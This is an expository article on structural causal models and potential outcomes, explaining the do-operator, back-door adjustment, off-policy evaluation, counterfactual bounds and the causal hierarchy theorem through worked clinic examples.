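# Structural causal models and potential outcomes in the analysis of agents' decisions and rewards

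## Structural causal models and the do-operator

Structural causal models and potential outcomes are two mathematical languages for describing what an action would cause, and what would have happened had someone acted differently. Epidemiologists and economists use them to estimate the effects of treatments and policies from data. Artificial intelligence researchers use them to design agents that choose actions based on the results they expect, and to analyse what such agents have reason to do. The potential outcomes approach comes from statistics. The structural approach began in econometrics in the 1940s, and in the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl combined it with graphs and developed it into a general theory.

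Structural causal models and potential outcomes both address an old problem. Medical records show how people who took a drug fared, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe it needs to know what the drug does. A drug that helps can look harmful in the records, or the reverse, and more records of the same kind don't fix this.

### Policies and rewards

A decision problem consists of an agent (such as a person, a firm, or a computer program), the actions it can take, and an outcome that its action affects. A reward function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A policy is a rule that selects an action, or assigns a probability to each action, based on what the agent has observed.

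The outcome usually depends on chance too, so the standard score for a policy π is its expected reward, E_π[R(Y)]. This is the probability-weighted average of the reward R(Y) over all possible outcomes when the agent follows π. An optimal policy has the highest expected reward of the available policies. When the agent makes a sequence of decisions, the reward is normally a sum over the steps, often with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error, uses scores of this kind.

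The policies available to an agent depend on what it can observe. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives an example with two stages of treatment. The patient's initial condition takes one of two equally likely values, and the outcome is good exactly when the second treatment differs from that value. With the same patients and the same reward, a policy that can use the initial condition to choose the second treatment succeeds every time, while one that can use only the patient's current condition succeeds half the time.

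Most of the difficulty in E_π[R(Y)] comes from the subscript π. The expectation is over what would happen if the agent followed π, but the agent's data may come entirely from a period when someone else chose the actions.

### What a structural causal model contains

A structural causal model, or SCM, has four parts:

- background variables, written U, which stand for everything outside the model that still affects it;
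- observed variables, written V, such as a treatment and a recovery;
- one equation for each observed variable, which fixes its value from its direct causes and from background variables;
- a probability distribution P(U) over the background variables.

All the randomness in the model comes from the background variables U. As long as no variable causes itself, directly or through other variables, a full setting u of the background variables determines the value of every other variable. Each u can represent one unit or situation, such as one patient with every fact about that patient that is relevant to the model.

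In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl (1995) reads the equals sign in a structural equation as "is determined by", a one-way relation, unlike equality in ordinary algebra. An equation for recovery in terms of treatment gives what recovery would be under each treatment, even if the other equations change. Rearranging it does not give an equation for what determines treatment.

Every SCM has a causal graph, in which each observed variable is a point and an arrow runs from one variable to another when the first appears in the second's equation. A dashed two-headed arrow joins two variables whose equations share a background variable or contain correlated background variables. The graph shows which variables depend on which, but omits the quantitative details. An arrow from A to B means only that A might affect B directly, so the graph's substantive assumptions are in its missing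 arrows, which rule out direct effects.

A small model of a clinic shows all of this at work. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee use it, and Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, derive its numbers step by step. Patients with a chronic disease receive one of two treatments, X = 0 or X = 1, and either recover (Y = 1) or do not (Y = 0). The single background variable U is the patient's age, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With the model's one adjustable coefficient set to 0.1, the equations are:

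- U is uniform on (0, 1);
- X = 1 if U < 0.8, and X = 0 otherwise;
- Y = 1 if U < 0.4 − 0.1X, and Y = 0 otherwise.

The second line describes the physicians, who see each patient's age and give treatment 1 to everyone except the oldest fifth. The third line describes the patients' biology. Everyone younger than 0.4 recovers on treatment 0, but only those younger than 0.3 recover on treatment 1. So treatment 0 is better, and no patient does worse on it.

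If privacy rules keep age out of the records, an agent that has to choose treatments sees only X and Y for past patients. The agent's causal graph has an arrow from X to Y and a dashed two-headed arrow between them representing the unobserved age.

### Seeing a treatment and setting it

The agent might start with the recovery rates in the records. Patients who received treatment 0 are all aged 0.8 or over, and nobody of that age recovers on either treatment, so

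P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.

Patients who received treatment 1 are all younger than 0.8, and those younger than 0.3 recovered:

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = P(U < 0.3 | U < 0.8) = 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375.

Treatment 1 looks far better. Treatment 0 has not cured a single person.

To ask what the treatments do, the agent needs a different operation. The do-operator, do(X = x), replaces the equation for X by the constant x and leaves every other equation as it was. The distribution of the background variables stays the same as well. In the clinic, do(X = 0) deletes the physicians' rule and writes X = 0 in its place; the patients' ages and their biology do not change. The altered model then gives

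P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = P(U < 0.4) = 0.4

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = P(U < 0.3) = 0.3.

The ranking has reversed, because 40 per cent would recover if the clinic gave everybody treatment 0, compared with 30 per cent if it gave everybody treatment 1.

The same operation works for a single patient. The potential response Y_x(u), a notation from the potential-outcome tradition, is the solution for Y in the altered model when the background variables have the values u. A patient with u = 0.35 has Y_0(u) = 1 and Y_1(u) = 0, so this patient recovers on treatment 0 but not on treatment 1. Sorting the whole population by age shows where each of the figures above comes from.

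| Age u | Share of patients | Treatment the physicians give | Recovery in the records | Y_0(u) | Y_1(u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | 30% | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 10% | 1 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 40% | 1 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 and over | 20% | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |

The choice of treatment matters only for the patients in the second row, and the physicians give all of them the wrong treatment. The records do not show this because no patient in that row received treatment 0.

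Age is a confounder here. It affects both the action and the outcome, so their observed association differs from the action's effect. The physicians give treatment 0 only to old patients, and old patients do not recover. Comparing the two treatment groups in the records therefore compares old people with younger people, and the difference in age outweighs the difference between the treatments. Setting X by do(X = x) removes age's influence on treatment, so both recovery rates refer to the same population.

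A randomised trial carries out the intervention that the do-operator represents. A coin flip replaces the physicians' rule, so both arms have the same mix of ages, and with enough patients their recovery rates would be 0.4 and 0.3.

To evaluate a policy, the analyst replaces the equation for X with the policy's rule instead of a constant. For an agent that cannot see age and gives treatment 1 with probability p, the expected value of Y is 0.4 − 0.1p, which is highest at p = 0. If p = 0.8, the agent gives treatment 1 as often as the physicians do, but its recovery rate is 0.32, whereas theirs is 0.3. The agent does better because it assigns treatments at random, so a fifth of the patients whom treatment 1 would have failed get the other treatment.

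*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between seeing and doing with a simple game in which X is the sum of two dice and Y is their difference. If a player sees that the sum is 2, both dice must show 1, so the difference is certainly 0. Announcing a sum of 2 whatever the dice show is the intervention do(X = 2). It does not affect the dice, so the probability that the difference is 0 stays at 1/6.

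The idea of representing an action by changing an equation is older than Pearl's work. The economist Trygve Haavelmo used it in 1943, and Robert Strotz and Herman Wold spoke of "wiping out" equations in 1960. Pearl's 1995 paper uses "set" for the operator later written as "do".

The definition assumes that the intervention changes one equation and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Forcing patients to take a drug they object to may affect their recovery in ways that taking it willingly would not, and in that case the analyst has to include the effect of the coercion in the model.

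### Three layers of causal questions

Pearl sorts causal questions into three layers, which go by the names of seeing, doing and imagining. The clinic supplies an example of each.

A question about seeing is what share of the patients who received treatment 1 recovered. This share, 0.375, can be computed directly from the records. A question about doing is what share would recover if the clinic gave treatment 1 to everyone. The answer is 0.3, the recovery rate under a policy that nobody has tried. A question about imagining is whether a particular patient who received treatment 1 and did not recover would have recovered on treatment 0. The corresponding probability is P(Y_0 = 1 | X = 1, Y = 0). Questions of this third kind, called counterfactuals, involve two versions of events for the same patient, one of which did not happen.

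With a complete SCM, we can answer questions in all three layers by adding up the probabilities of the settings u that fit the description. Bareinboim, Correa and their co-authors prove that for all SCMs except a set of measure zero, data from one layer leave some questions in the layers above it undetermined. Even unlimited observational data therefore don't generally determine what an action would do, nor do unlimited experimental data generally determine what would have happened had things been different.

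The clinic example shows this if we change the recovery rule to "Y = 1 if U < 0.2 + 0.1X". On treatment 1, patients younger than 0.3 still recover. On treatment 0, patients younger than 0.2 would now recover, but the physicians give treatment 0 only to patients aged 0.8 and over, so none of those recover, as before. The second clinic therefore produces the same records as the first. But in the second clinic do(X = 0) gives a recovery rate of 0.2 and do(X = 1) gives 0.3, so treatment 1 is the right choice. An agent with only the records and the graph cannot tell which clinic it is in, because the two models also have the same graph.

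A quantity is identifiable when the stated assumptions and the available kind of data together determine its value. To prove that a quantity is not identifiable, it is enough to find two models that satisfy the assumptions and match on the data but differ in the value of the quantity, as the two clinics do.

### The back-door formula and the do-calculus

In many cases the confounder, or something that stands between it and the action, does appear in the records. The most used result in the field then applies. A set of observed variables Z satisfies the back-door criterion for the effect of X on Y if no variable in Z is an effect of X, and if Z blocks every path in the graph between X and Y that begins with an arrow pointing into X. Such paths enter X "through the back door", and they carry association that X did not cause. Z blocks a path by containing a variable on it, with one exception: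 where two arrows on the path meet head to head, the path is already blocked, and including that meeting point (or one of its effects) opens it. When the criterion holds,

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

The adjustment formula averages the outcome rates for action x within each group z, weighting each rate by the group's share of the whole population. The observed rate P(y | x) differs only in its weights, which are P(z | x), each group's share among those who received x.

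A second medical model by Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues shows how much observed survival rates can differ from the rates under intervention. A quarter of a population has a natural resistance to a disease. Resistant people tend to develop hypertension, and physicians respond to hypertension by prescribing a drug. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. In the records, 74 per cent of those who took the drug survived, against 32 per cent of those who did not. Survival would be 25 per cent if everyone took the drug and 40 per cent if nobody did.

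Resistance is unobserved in this model, but hypertension is recorded, and conditioning on it blocks the back-door path from the drug through hypertension and resistance to survival, so the adjustment formula applies. Among patients who took the drug, all of those with hypertension survived, compared with 1.6 per cent of those without it. Hypertensive patients make up 74 per cent of those who took the drug, which is why survival is high among them, but only 23.75 per cent of the population. Weighting the two survival rates by population shares gives 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25, the probability of survival if everyone were given the drug. The same calculation for withholding the drug gives 0.4.

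Lifting the privacy rules would not make the formula work for the first clinic, because the formula has a second condition, positivity, which requires every action to have a positive probability in every group. Adjusting for age requires the recovery rate of young patients on treatment 0, but no young patients receive it because age dictates the treatment. The two rival clinics above match on every patient's age as well as on X and Y, so only an experiment or a further assumption about how the treatments work can distinguish them.

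The back-door formula is a special case of a more general tool, the do-calculus, which converts expressions containing a do-operator into ones containing only quantities the analyst has data on. Each of its three rules applies only when the causal graph passes a specified test. The first lets the analyst add or drop an observation that is irrelevant to the outcome. The second lets the analyst replace an action on a variable with an observation of it, or the reverse, when no back-door path remains open between that variable and the outcome. The third lets the analyst add or drop an action that has no effect on the outcome. Deriving the back-door formula takes two steps. Within a group z, the second rule replaces P(y | do(x), z) with P(y | x, z), and the third replaces P(z | do(x)) with P(z), since the action does not affect Z.

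Longer derivations can identify effects that no back-door adjustment can. In Pearl's example, a hidden genotype may cause both a craving for nicotine and lung cancer, so no recorded variable blocks the back-door path from smoking to cancer. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the genotype does not directly affect the tar, then data on smoking, tar and cancer are enough to compute the effect of smoking on cancer.

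When Pearl published the rules in 1995, he left open whether they were sufficient to derive every identifiable effect. Huang and Valtorta, and independently Shpitser and Pearl, proved in 2006 that they are. It follows, as Pearl (2012) notes in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, that an effect is not identifiable if the rules cannot remove the do-operator from it. This result assumes that the analyst knows the graph and the joint distribution of all the observed variables. If the analyst knows only the distributions of some subsets of those variables, the rules may not be sufficient. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, construct a case with four observed variables in which the graph and the joint distributions of three pairs determine the joint distribution of a fourth pair, but no sequence of the rules derives it.

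All of these results depend on a graph that somebody has drawn. Pearl named this as the basic limitation of his method, because the conclusions rest on the causal assumptions in the graph, which observational studies usually cannot test. An analyst cannot solve this by drawing extra arrows as a precaution. Without further assumptions about the form of the equations, adding an arrow can make an identifiable effect unidentifiable, but never the reverse.

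## Potential outcomes and their relation to structural models

The potential outcomes framework assigns each unit, such as a patient on a given day, one outcome Y(x) for every action x that someone might take. It requires neither equations nor a graph. With two possible treatments, a patient has two potential outcomes, Y(0) and Y(1), and the effect of treatment on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in 1923 for randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin extended it to observational data in 1974, so it is often called the Neyman-Rubin framework.

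A patient receives only one of the two treatments, so researchers never observe both outcomes. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Recruiting more patients doesn't solve it, because each new patient is also missing one outcome. Researchers therefore usually estimate the average causal effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. It equals E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], and these two averages can be estimated from different patients.

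### The assumptions that fill the blanks

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe the assumptions that connect the outcomes we see to the potential ones.

- **Consistency.** If a unit received action x, its observed outcome Y equals Y(x). This fails when one label covers several actions with different results. A person can stop being obese through diet, exercise or surgery, and each may affect the heart differently, so "the outcome if not obese" has no single value.
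- **No interference.** A unit's outcome depends on its own action and not on anyone else's. Vaccines break this assumption, because a person's risk of infection also depends on how many neighbours have had the vaccine.
- **Ignorability.** Among units with the same recorded characteristics Z, the action is independent of each potential outcome Y(x). Motivated people may be more likely to join a job-training programme and also more likely to find work without it. If the records omit motivation, ignorability fails.
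- **Positivity.** This is the same condition that the back-door formula needs and that the clinic's physicians broke by choosing treatments by age.

Positivity can also hold in theory but fail in practice. Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks*, give a model in which everybody has some chance of each treatment, but people with extreme characteristics are almost certain to get a particular one. In a finite sample, everyone with similar extreme characteristics may receive the same treatment.

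Under these assumptions the average outcome of an action follows from the data in three steps:

E[Y(x)] = Σ_z E[Y(x) | z] P(z)

= Σ_z E[Y(x) | X = x, z] P(z), by ignorability

= Σ_z E[Y | X = x, z] P(z), by consistency.

Positivity ensures that each group contains units to average over. The last line is the back-door adjustment formula again. Here the analyst assumes ignorability instead of deriving it from a graph with the back-door criterion.

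A randomised experiment makes ignorability true by design. A coin flip is independent of a patient's potential outcomes, so E[Y | X = 1] = E[Y(1) | X = 1] = E[Y(1)], and the same holds for treatment 0. The difference between the two arms' average outcomes is then an unbiased estimate of the average causal effect. Neyman also proposed estimating the variance of this difference by dividing the variance of outcomes within each arm by the arm's size and adding the two results. This formula tends to overestimate the variance. The exact variance also depends on how much the effect differs from patient to patient, which nobody can measure without seeing both of each patient's potential outcomes.

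### Valuing a new policy from old decisions

An agent often has a log of decisions made under another policy and wants to know how well a new policy would have done. Bareinboim and colleagues use the term "off-policy learning" for learning from such a log. Suppose the old policy assigned action x to units with characteristics z with probability e(x | z), and the new policy would assign it with probability π(x | z). The value of the new policy is V(π) = E[Σ_x π(x | Z) Y(x)].

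The useful rows of the log are those in which the old policy did something the new one might do, but the old policy produced them in the wrong proportions. Inverse-probability weighting corrects the proportions by multiplying each outcome by w = π(X | Z) / e(X | Z). Then

E[wY] = Σ_z P(z) Σ_x e(x | z) × [π(x | z) / e(x | z)] × E[Y | x, z]

= Σ_z P(z) Σ_x π(x | z) E[Y(x) | z] = V(π).

The old policy's probabilities cancel, and E[Y | x, z] equals E[Y(x) | z] under ignorability and consistency. The estimate is the average of w_i Y_i over the n rows.

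The following invented log has 200 patients, 100 with mild cases and 100 with severe cases. The new policy gives treatment 0 to every mild case and treatment 1 to every severe case.

| Case | Treatment in the log | Old probability e | New probability π | Patients | Recovered | Weight π/e | Weighted recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mild | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 20 | 18 | 5 | 90 |
| mild | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 80 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
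| severe | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| severe | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 50 | 25 | 2 | 50 |

The estimated recovery rate under the new policy is 140/200 = 0.7, compared with 117/200 = 0.585 under the old one. Simply averaging the 70 rows on which the policies agree would give 43/70 = 0.61, which is too low because severe cases make up 50 of those 70 rows but only half of all patients.

Large weights make the estimate unstable. If the old policy had given mild cases treatment 0 only one time in a hundred, the log would contain about one such patient, with a weight of 100. Whether that one patient recovered would change the estimate by 0.5.

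If a computer program made the old decisions using only recorded facts and a random number generator, its operators know the propensity score e exactly, and ignorability holds by construction. If people made the decisions, the analyst has to estimate e and assume that the people didn't act on anything relevant that the log leaves out. The analyst can't confirm this assumption from the log alone.

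### Four types of unit

When the action and the outcome each have two values, there are four possible pairs of potential outcomes. In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2026) name these pairs using the example of a treatment that may save a patient's life, and use them to define losses that depend on both potential outcomes.

| Type | Y(0), untreated | Y(1), treated |
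|---|---|---|
| Never survivor | dies | dies |
| Responder | dies | survives |
| Harmed | survives | dies |
| Always survivor | survives | survives |

A treated patient who survives could be a responder or an always survivor. To find out which, we would need to know whether the patient would have survived without treatment. Every other combination of treatment and outcome also fits two types, so we cannot determine any patient's type from their record.

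Randomisation doesn't solve this. Suppose a large trial finds that 60 per cent survive with treatment and 50 per cent without. These results would appear if 10 per cent were responders, 50 per cent always survivors and 40 per cent never survivors, with nobody harmed by the treatment. They would also appear if 50 per cent were responders, 10 per cent were always survivors, and the treatment would kill the other 40 per cent. The trial identifies only the difference between the shares of responders and harmed, which is the average causal effect.

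### Translating between the two languages

An SCM generates potential outcomes, because its potential response Y_x(u) is the potential outcome Y(x) of the unit that u describes. The earlier table of clinic patients by age could list both potential outcomes for everyone only because we knew the model's equations. If we treat recovery as survival, the patients under 0.3 are always-survivors, those from 0.3 to 0.4 are the harmed, and the rest are never-survivors.

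The translation also works in the other direction. We can take the pair (Y(0), Y(1)) as the background variable and let the equation for Y select the entry that matches X. With several variables, though, an arbitrary collection of potential outcomes may not come from any SCM, because structural equations make potential outcomes obey certain rules. Two of them are:

- composition: if W_x(u) = w, then Y_xw(u) = Y_x(u);
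- effectiveness: X_xw(u) = x.

Composition means that if W would equal w when we set X to x, then also setting W to w changes nothing. Consistency is the special case with no initial intervention. For example, if a patient takes a drug, making the patient take it would not change the outcome. Effectiveness means that if we set a variable to x, it equals x.

A third rule, reversibility, matters when variables influence each other in a loop. For two different variables Y and W, if setting W to w gives Y = y, and setting Y to y gives W = w, then Y equals y without either intervention. In models without loops, reversibility follows from composition.

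David Galles and Judea Pearl proved in 1998 that composition and effectiveness, together with some more elementary axioms, are complete for SCMs whose variables have a known causal order. This means that every statement about potential outcomes that holds in all such models can be derived from the axioms. In *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, Halpern extended the result to all models without loops and, by including reversibility, to models with loops whose equations always have exactly one solution.

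Ibeling and Icard (2023) used these results in *Comparing Causal Frameworks* to determine exactly when the two frameworks are equivalent. They define a Rubin causal model as a population of units with a list of potential outcomes, which may omit some interventions. Assuming effectiveness, they prove that such a model comes from an SCM exactly when we can fill in the missing potential outcomes so that the full list satisfies composition and reversibility. The potential outcomes framework is therefore more general, but only because it permits violations of these rules.

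Ibeling and Icard also explain how violations of composition can arise. Suppose a person took 300 mg of aspirin and felt well, but would have felt ill on 600 mg, the dose used in an experiment. If a model records only whether people took aspirin, this person took it and felt well, yet setting aspirin to "taken" would make them ill. This violates composition, and recording the dose removes the violation. Ibeling and Icard prove that every Rubin causal model is a coarser description of some model that comes from an SCM.

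Applied researchers sometimes rely on composition without stating it. In trials where some patients ignore their assigned treatment, a standard method estimates the treatment's effect on those who would comply with either assignment by dividing the effect of assignment on the outcome by its effect on which treatment patients take. The usual justification is that nobody does the opposite of what they are told and that assignment affects the outcome only through the treatment taken. Ibeling and Icard construct models that satisfy both conditions and give the same value for every measurable quantity. The ratio is 0.5 in all of them, but the true effect ranges from 0.5 to 0.75. If composition is also assumed, the true effect must equal the ratio.

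### The dispute over which to use

Because the frameworks are so close mathematically, their supporters mostly disagree about which assumptions researchers can state clearly and judge well. The economist Guido Imbens, a collaborator of Rubin's, defends potential outcomes in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), arguing that a cause should be something that somebody could manipulate, at least in principle. He finds the meaning of do(obesity = x) unclear if the effect depends on whether people lose weight through diet, exercise or surgery. Pearl answers that the expression describes a virtual intervention in which nature sets obesity and leaves everything else intact, so the effect is well defined even if nobody can carry out the intervention. Imbens replies that policymakers need the effects of policies they could adopt.

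Imbens has the stronger argument when the aim is to choose an action, because an effect that depends on the method cannot guide the choice until someone specifies the method. The disagreement matters less for an agent comparing its available actions, since by definition it can carry out all of them.

Imbens also prefers potential outcomes because they fit the study designs that economists use. As he and Rubin pointed out in 1995, graphs don't naturally express conditions such as "nobody does the opposite of what they are told", which many of these designs need. He adds that books on causal graphs mostly use toy models and contain little on estimation from finite samples.

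Pearl's main complaint is that researchers cannot judge whether ignorability holds, meaning whether an action is independent of unobserved outcomes within groups defined by other variables. Drawing a graph breaks this assumption into smaller claims that are easier to judge. For example, a doctor can assess whether age affects which treatment a patient gets.

A graph can also show that adjusting for a variable would introduce bias. Gorbach and her colleagues discuss a study, restricted to mothers without diabetes, of whether very premature birth affects a child's risk of type 1 diabetes. A mother's social circumstances may affect both premature birth and her own diabetes, and her genes may affect both her own diabetes and her child's. Two arrows then meet at the mother's diabetes, and selecting on it opens a path between premature birth and the child's diabetes. In an artificial example with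 the same graph, they find that adjusting for such a variable reduces the size of an average effect from 0.16 to 0.06. Following the common advice to adjust for everything measured before treatment would produce this error, although simulations suggest that the error is usually small.

Wang and colleagues recommend using potential outcomes to define the quantity of interest, and a graph or structural equations to decide whether the assumptions are plausible. They warn, however, that structural models often assume more than necessary, because analysts commonly take the background variables of different equations to be independent. When a binary characteristic Z affects a binary treatment X, and both affect a binary outcome Y, the joint distribution of all the potential outcomes has 127 free parameters. Assuming ignorability for the effect of X on Y reduces this to 123, while assuming independent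 background variables reduces it to 19.

The average causal effect doesn't need those 104 extra constraints. Most of them can't be tested by experiment because they relate outcomes from incompatible situations, such as which treatment a patient would get if old and how the same patient would fare if young.

Single-world intervention graphs, which Thomas Richardson and James Robins introduced in 2013, combine the two languages without these extra constraints. To represent setting X to x, the analyst splits X into two points. One is the treatment the patient would have received anyway, which keeps the incoming arrows, and the other is the fixed value x, which keeps the outgoing arrows. The outcome Y becomes Y(x). The analyst can then use the usual rules for blocked paths to check the graph for ignorability, meaning that X is independent of Y(x) given Z. Each graph represents only one setting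 of X, so Y(0) and Y(1) never appear together and the graph gives no information about how many patients belong to each of the four types.

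## Working out what would have happened, and when data cannot settle it

A patient at the clinic took treatment 1 and did not recover. Anyone who knows the clinic's full SCM can compute the probability that this patient would have recovered on treatment 0, but someone who has only data, however plentiful, can only narrow that probability to a range.

### Abduction, action and prediction

Pearl computes a counterfactual in three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction:

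1. Use what happened to update the probabilities of the background variables.
2. Replace the equation for the action with the alternative action, as the do-operator does.
3. Solve the altered equations using the updated probabilities.

In the clinic, physicians give treatment 1 to everyone younger than 0.8, and it works for those younger than 0.3. A patient who took it and did not recover must therefore be aged between 0.3 and 0.8, with every age in that range equally likely. Setting X to 0 does not change the patient's age. Treatment 0 works for patients younger than 0.4, so

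P(Y_0 = 1 | X = 1, Y = 0) = P(0.3 ≤ U < 0.4) / P(0.3 ≤ U < 0.8) = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

Without the first step, the answer would be 0.4, the recovery rate if everyone received treatment 0. But the patient did not recover on treatment 1, which rules out the youngest ages, at which both treatments work. The probability is therefore lower than 0.4.

The same steps can show whether physicians chose well for their patients. In the earlier model by Bareinboim and colleagues, a drug helps only resistant patients. Of the patients who died without the drug, about 2 per cent would have survived with it. Of those who lived without it, about 89 per cent would have died if they had taken it. The physicians were therefore mostly right to withhold the drug from these patients.

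### Twin networks

A twin network combines the three steps into a single calculation on a graph. In *Counterfactual Probabilities* (first presented in 1994), Balke and Pearl (2013) draw one copy of the variables for the actual world and another for the hypothetical one. The copies share background variables because changing the action does not change who the patient is.

For the clinic, the actual copy contains X and Y, and the hypothetical copy contains X* and Y*. Age U has arrows to X, Y and Y*, but not to X*, because the analyst sets X* directly. The analyst enters X = 1 and Y = 0 as observations, sets X* to 0, and computes the probability that Y* = 1 using any standard algorithm for probabilities on graphs. The textbook section *Counterfactual Reasoning* simplifies the graph by keeping a single copy of each variable that the action cannot affect.

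Balke and Pearl also simplify the background variables, U. However many facts U includes, each setting of U only determines how Y would respond to each value of X. When X and Y each have two values, there are four possible patterns of response, which are the four types of unit from the potential outcomes framework. The analyst can therefore replace U with a variable that records the unit's type.

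One example is a party that Ann and Bob might attend. Bob comes 90 per cent of the time when Ann comes, and stays away 90 per cent of the time when she doesn't. Tonight neither is there. Two explanations fit these figures but give different probabilities that Bob would have come if Ann had. If he misses her parties only because he is sometimes ill or busy, the probability is 90 per cent. If he misses them only because he is sometimes angry with her and does the opposite of what she does, it is 100 per cent, because tonight they both stayed away, so he cannot be angry.

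### A rival clinic with the same data

The clinic has the same problem. In a hypothetical second clinic, the physicians follow the same rule and treatment 1 works for the same patients, but treatment 0 works for those aged 0.3 to 0.7 instead of those younger than 0.4.

| Age u | Share of patients | Treatment given | Recovery in the records | Y_1(u), both clinics | Y_0(u), original clinic | Y_0(u), rival clinic |
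|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | 30% | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 10% | 1 | no | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 30% | 1 | no | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 10% | 1 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 and over | 20% | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two clinics produce identical records of treatment and recovery. A randomised trial would also give the same results in both, with 40 per cent recovering on treatment 0 and 30 per cent on treatment 1. But in the rival clinic no patient would recover on both treatments. Fifty per cent of all its patients took treatment 1 and did not recover. This group includes the 40 per cent of all patients who would have recovered on treatment 0, so the answer to the counterfactual question is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

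Every value between 0.2 and 0.8 is also possible. If treatment 0 works for patients aged from s to s + 0.4, with s anywhere from 0 to 0.3, the data stay the same and the answer is 0.2 + 2s.

No model that fits the data can go outside this range. Nobody who received treatment 0 from the physicians recovered, so the 40 per cent who would recover on it must all be among the 80 per cent who received treatment 1. At most 30 of those 40 can be among the patients who recovered anyway. At least 10 and at most 40 must then be among the 50 who did not. In general, let q be the share of the population who took treatment 1 and would have recovered on treatment 0. An analyst can calculate it as q = P(Y_0 = 1) − P(X = 0, Y = 1), taking the first term from the trial and the second from the records. The answer then lies between

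max(0, q − P(X = 1, Y = 1)) / P(X = 1, Y = 0) and min(q, P(X = 1, Y = 0)) / P(X = 1, Y = 0).

The range depends on both kinds of data. The records alone would allow any answer from 0 to 1, because they do not show how the patients who took treatment 1 would have fared on treatment 0.

A trial that also recorded ages would distinguish the two clinics, but only because age completely determines recovery in both. Real medical records rarely contain such a variable, and if any randomness remains, the same problem recurs within each age group.

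### The causal hierarchy theorem

This situation is normal. According to the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues, data from one layer almost always leave some questions in higher layers unanswered. An SCM drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

The counterfactual part of the proof takes two settings of the background variables that give different values of a potential outcome, and swaps those values with a small probability. The total for each action stays the same, but the swap changes which potential outcomes occur together. The rival clinic makes a large swap of this kind. Patients younger than 0.3 no longer recover on treatment 0, and an equal number aged 0.4 to 0.7 now do.

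In one extreme example, a fair coin determines whether a patient gets a treatment, and a second is the only other influence on survival. In one model, the patient survives if the second coin lands heads, whatever the treatment. In the other, treated patients survive on heads and untreated patients survive on tails. Half of the patients survive under every policy in both models, so the treatment would appear to do nothing in any experiment. But for a treated patient who died, the probability that they would have survived without treatment is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second.

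The theorem has exceptions. If Y always copies X, experiments reveal everything about how each unit would respond. Even where the theorem holds, data can settle particular counterfactuals. In the clinic, the share of all treatment 1 patients who would have recovered on treatment 0 is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 in both models. The answer becomes uncertain only when we also condition on how those patients actually fared.

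*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves that an analyst cannot, in general, use data to establish that a given case is one of the exceptions. The proof uses an earlier result that the hypotheses data can verify correspond to the open sets of a certain topology. The SCMs whose experiments settle all their counterfactuals form a "meager" set, which is too thin to contain one of these open sets. An analyst therefore cannot statistically verify any assumption strong enough to derive counterfactuals from experiments in general, even if the order in which the variables occur is known.

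### What monotonicity buys

Lawyers and epidemiologists often want to know whether an exposure was responsible for an outcome. Three quantities, the probabilities of causation, make this precise for an exposure x with alternative x′ and an outcome y with alternative y′:

- The probability of necessity, P(Y_x′ = y′ | x, y), is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the exposure, given that both occurred.
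- The probability of sufficiency, P(Y_x = y | x′, y′), is the probability that the exposure would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency, P(Y_x = y, Y_x′ = y′), is the share of the population in which the outcome would occur with the exposure and not without it.

If the exposure is treatment 1 and the outcome is failure to recover, the clinic question is about the probability of necessity. Ibeling and Icard show that experiments leave each of the three undetermined except in a meager set of models.

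The usual way to get a single number is to assume monotonicity, meaning that the treatment never helps some units and harms others. Under this assumption, everyone in the clinic who recovers on treatment 1 would also recover on treatment 0. The two groups then overlap as much as possible, and the answer is 0.2, the lower bound. The original clinic satisfies this assumption and the rival does not.

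The assumption has a similar effect in the earlier trial, where 60 per cent survive with treatment and 50 per cent without. If the treatment harms nobody, the extra 10 per cent are the only patients whose lives it saves, so the probability that a treated survivor would have died without it is 10/60, or one in six. Without the assumption, the probability could be anything from one in six to five in six. In Ann and Bob's case, Balke and Pearl suggest assuming that Bob is never spiteful. The probability that he would have come is then exactly 8/9, the lowest value his attendance record allows.

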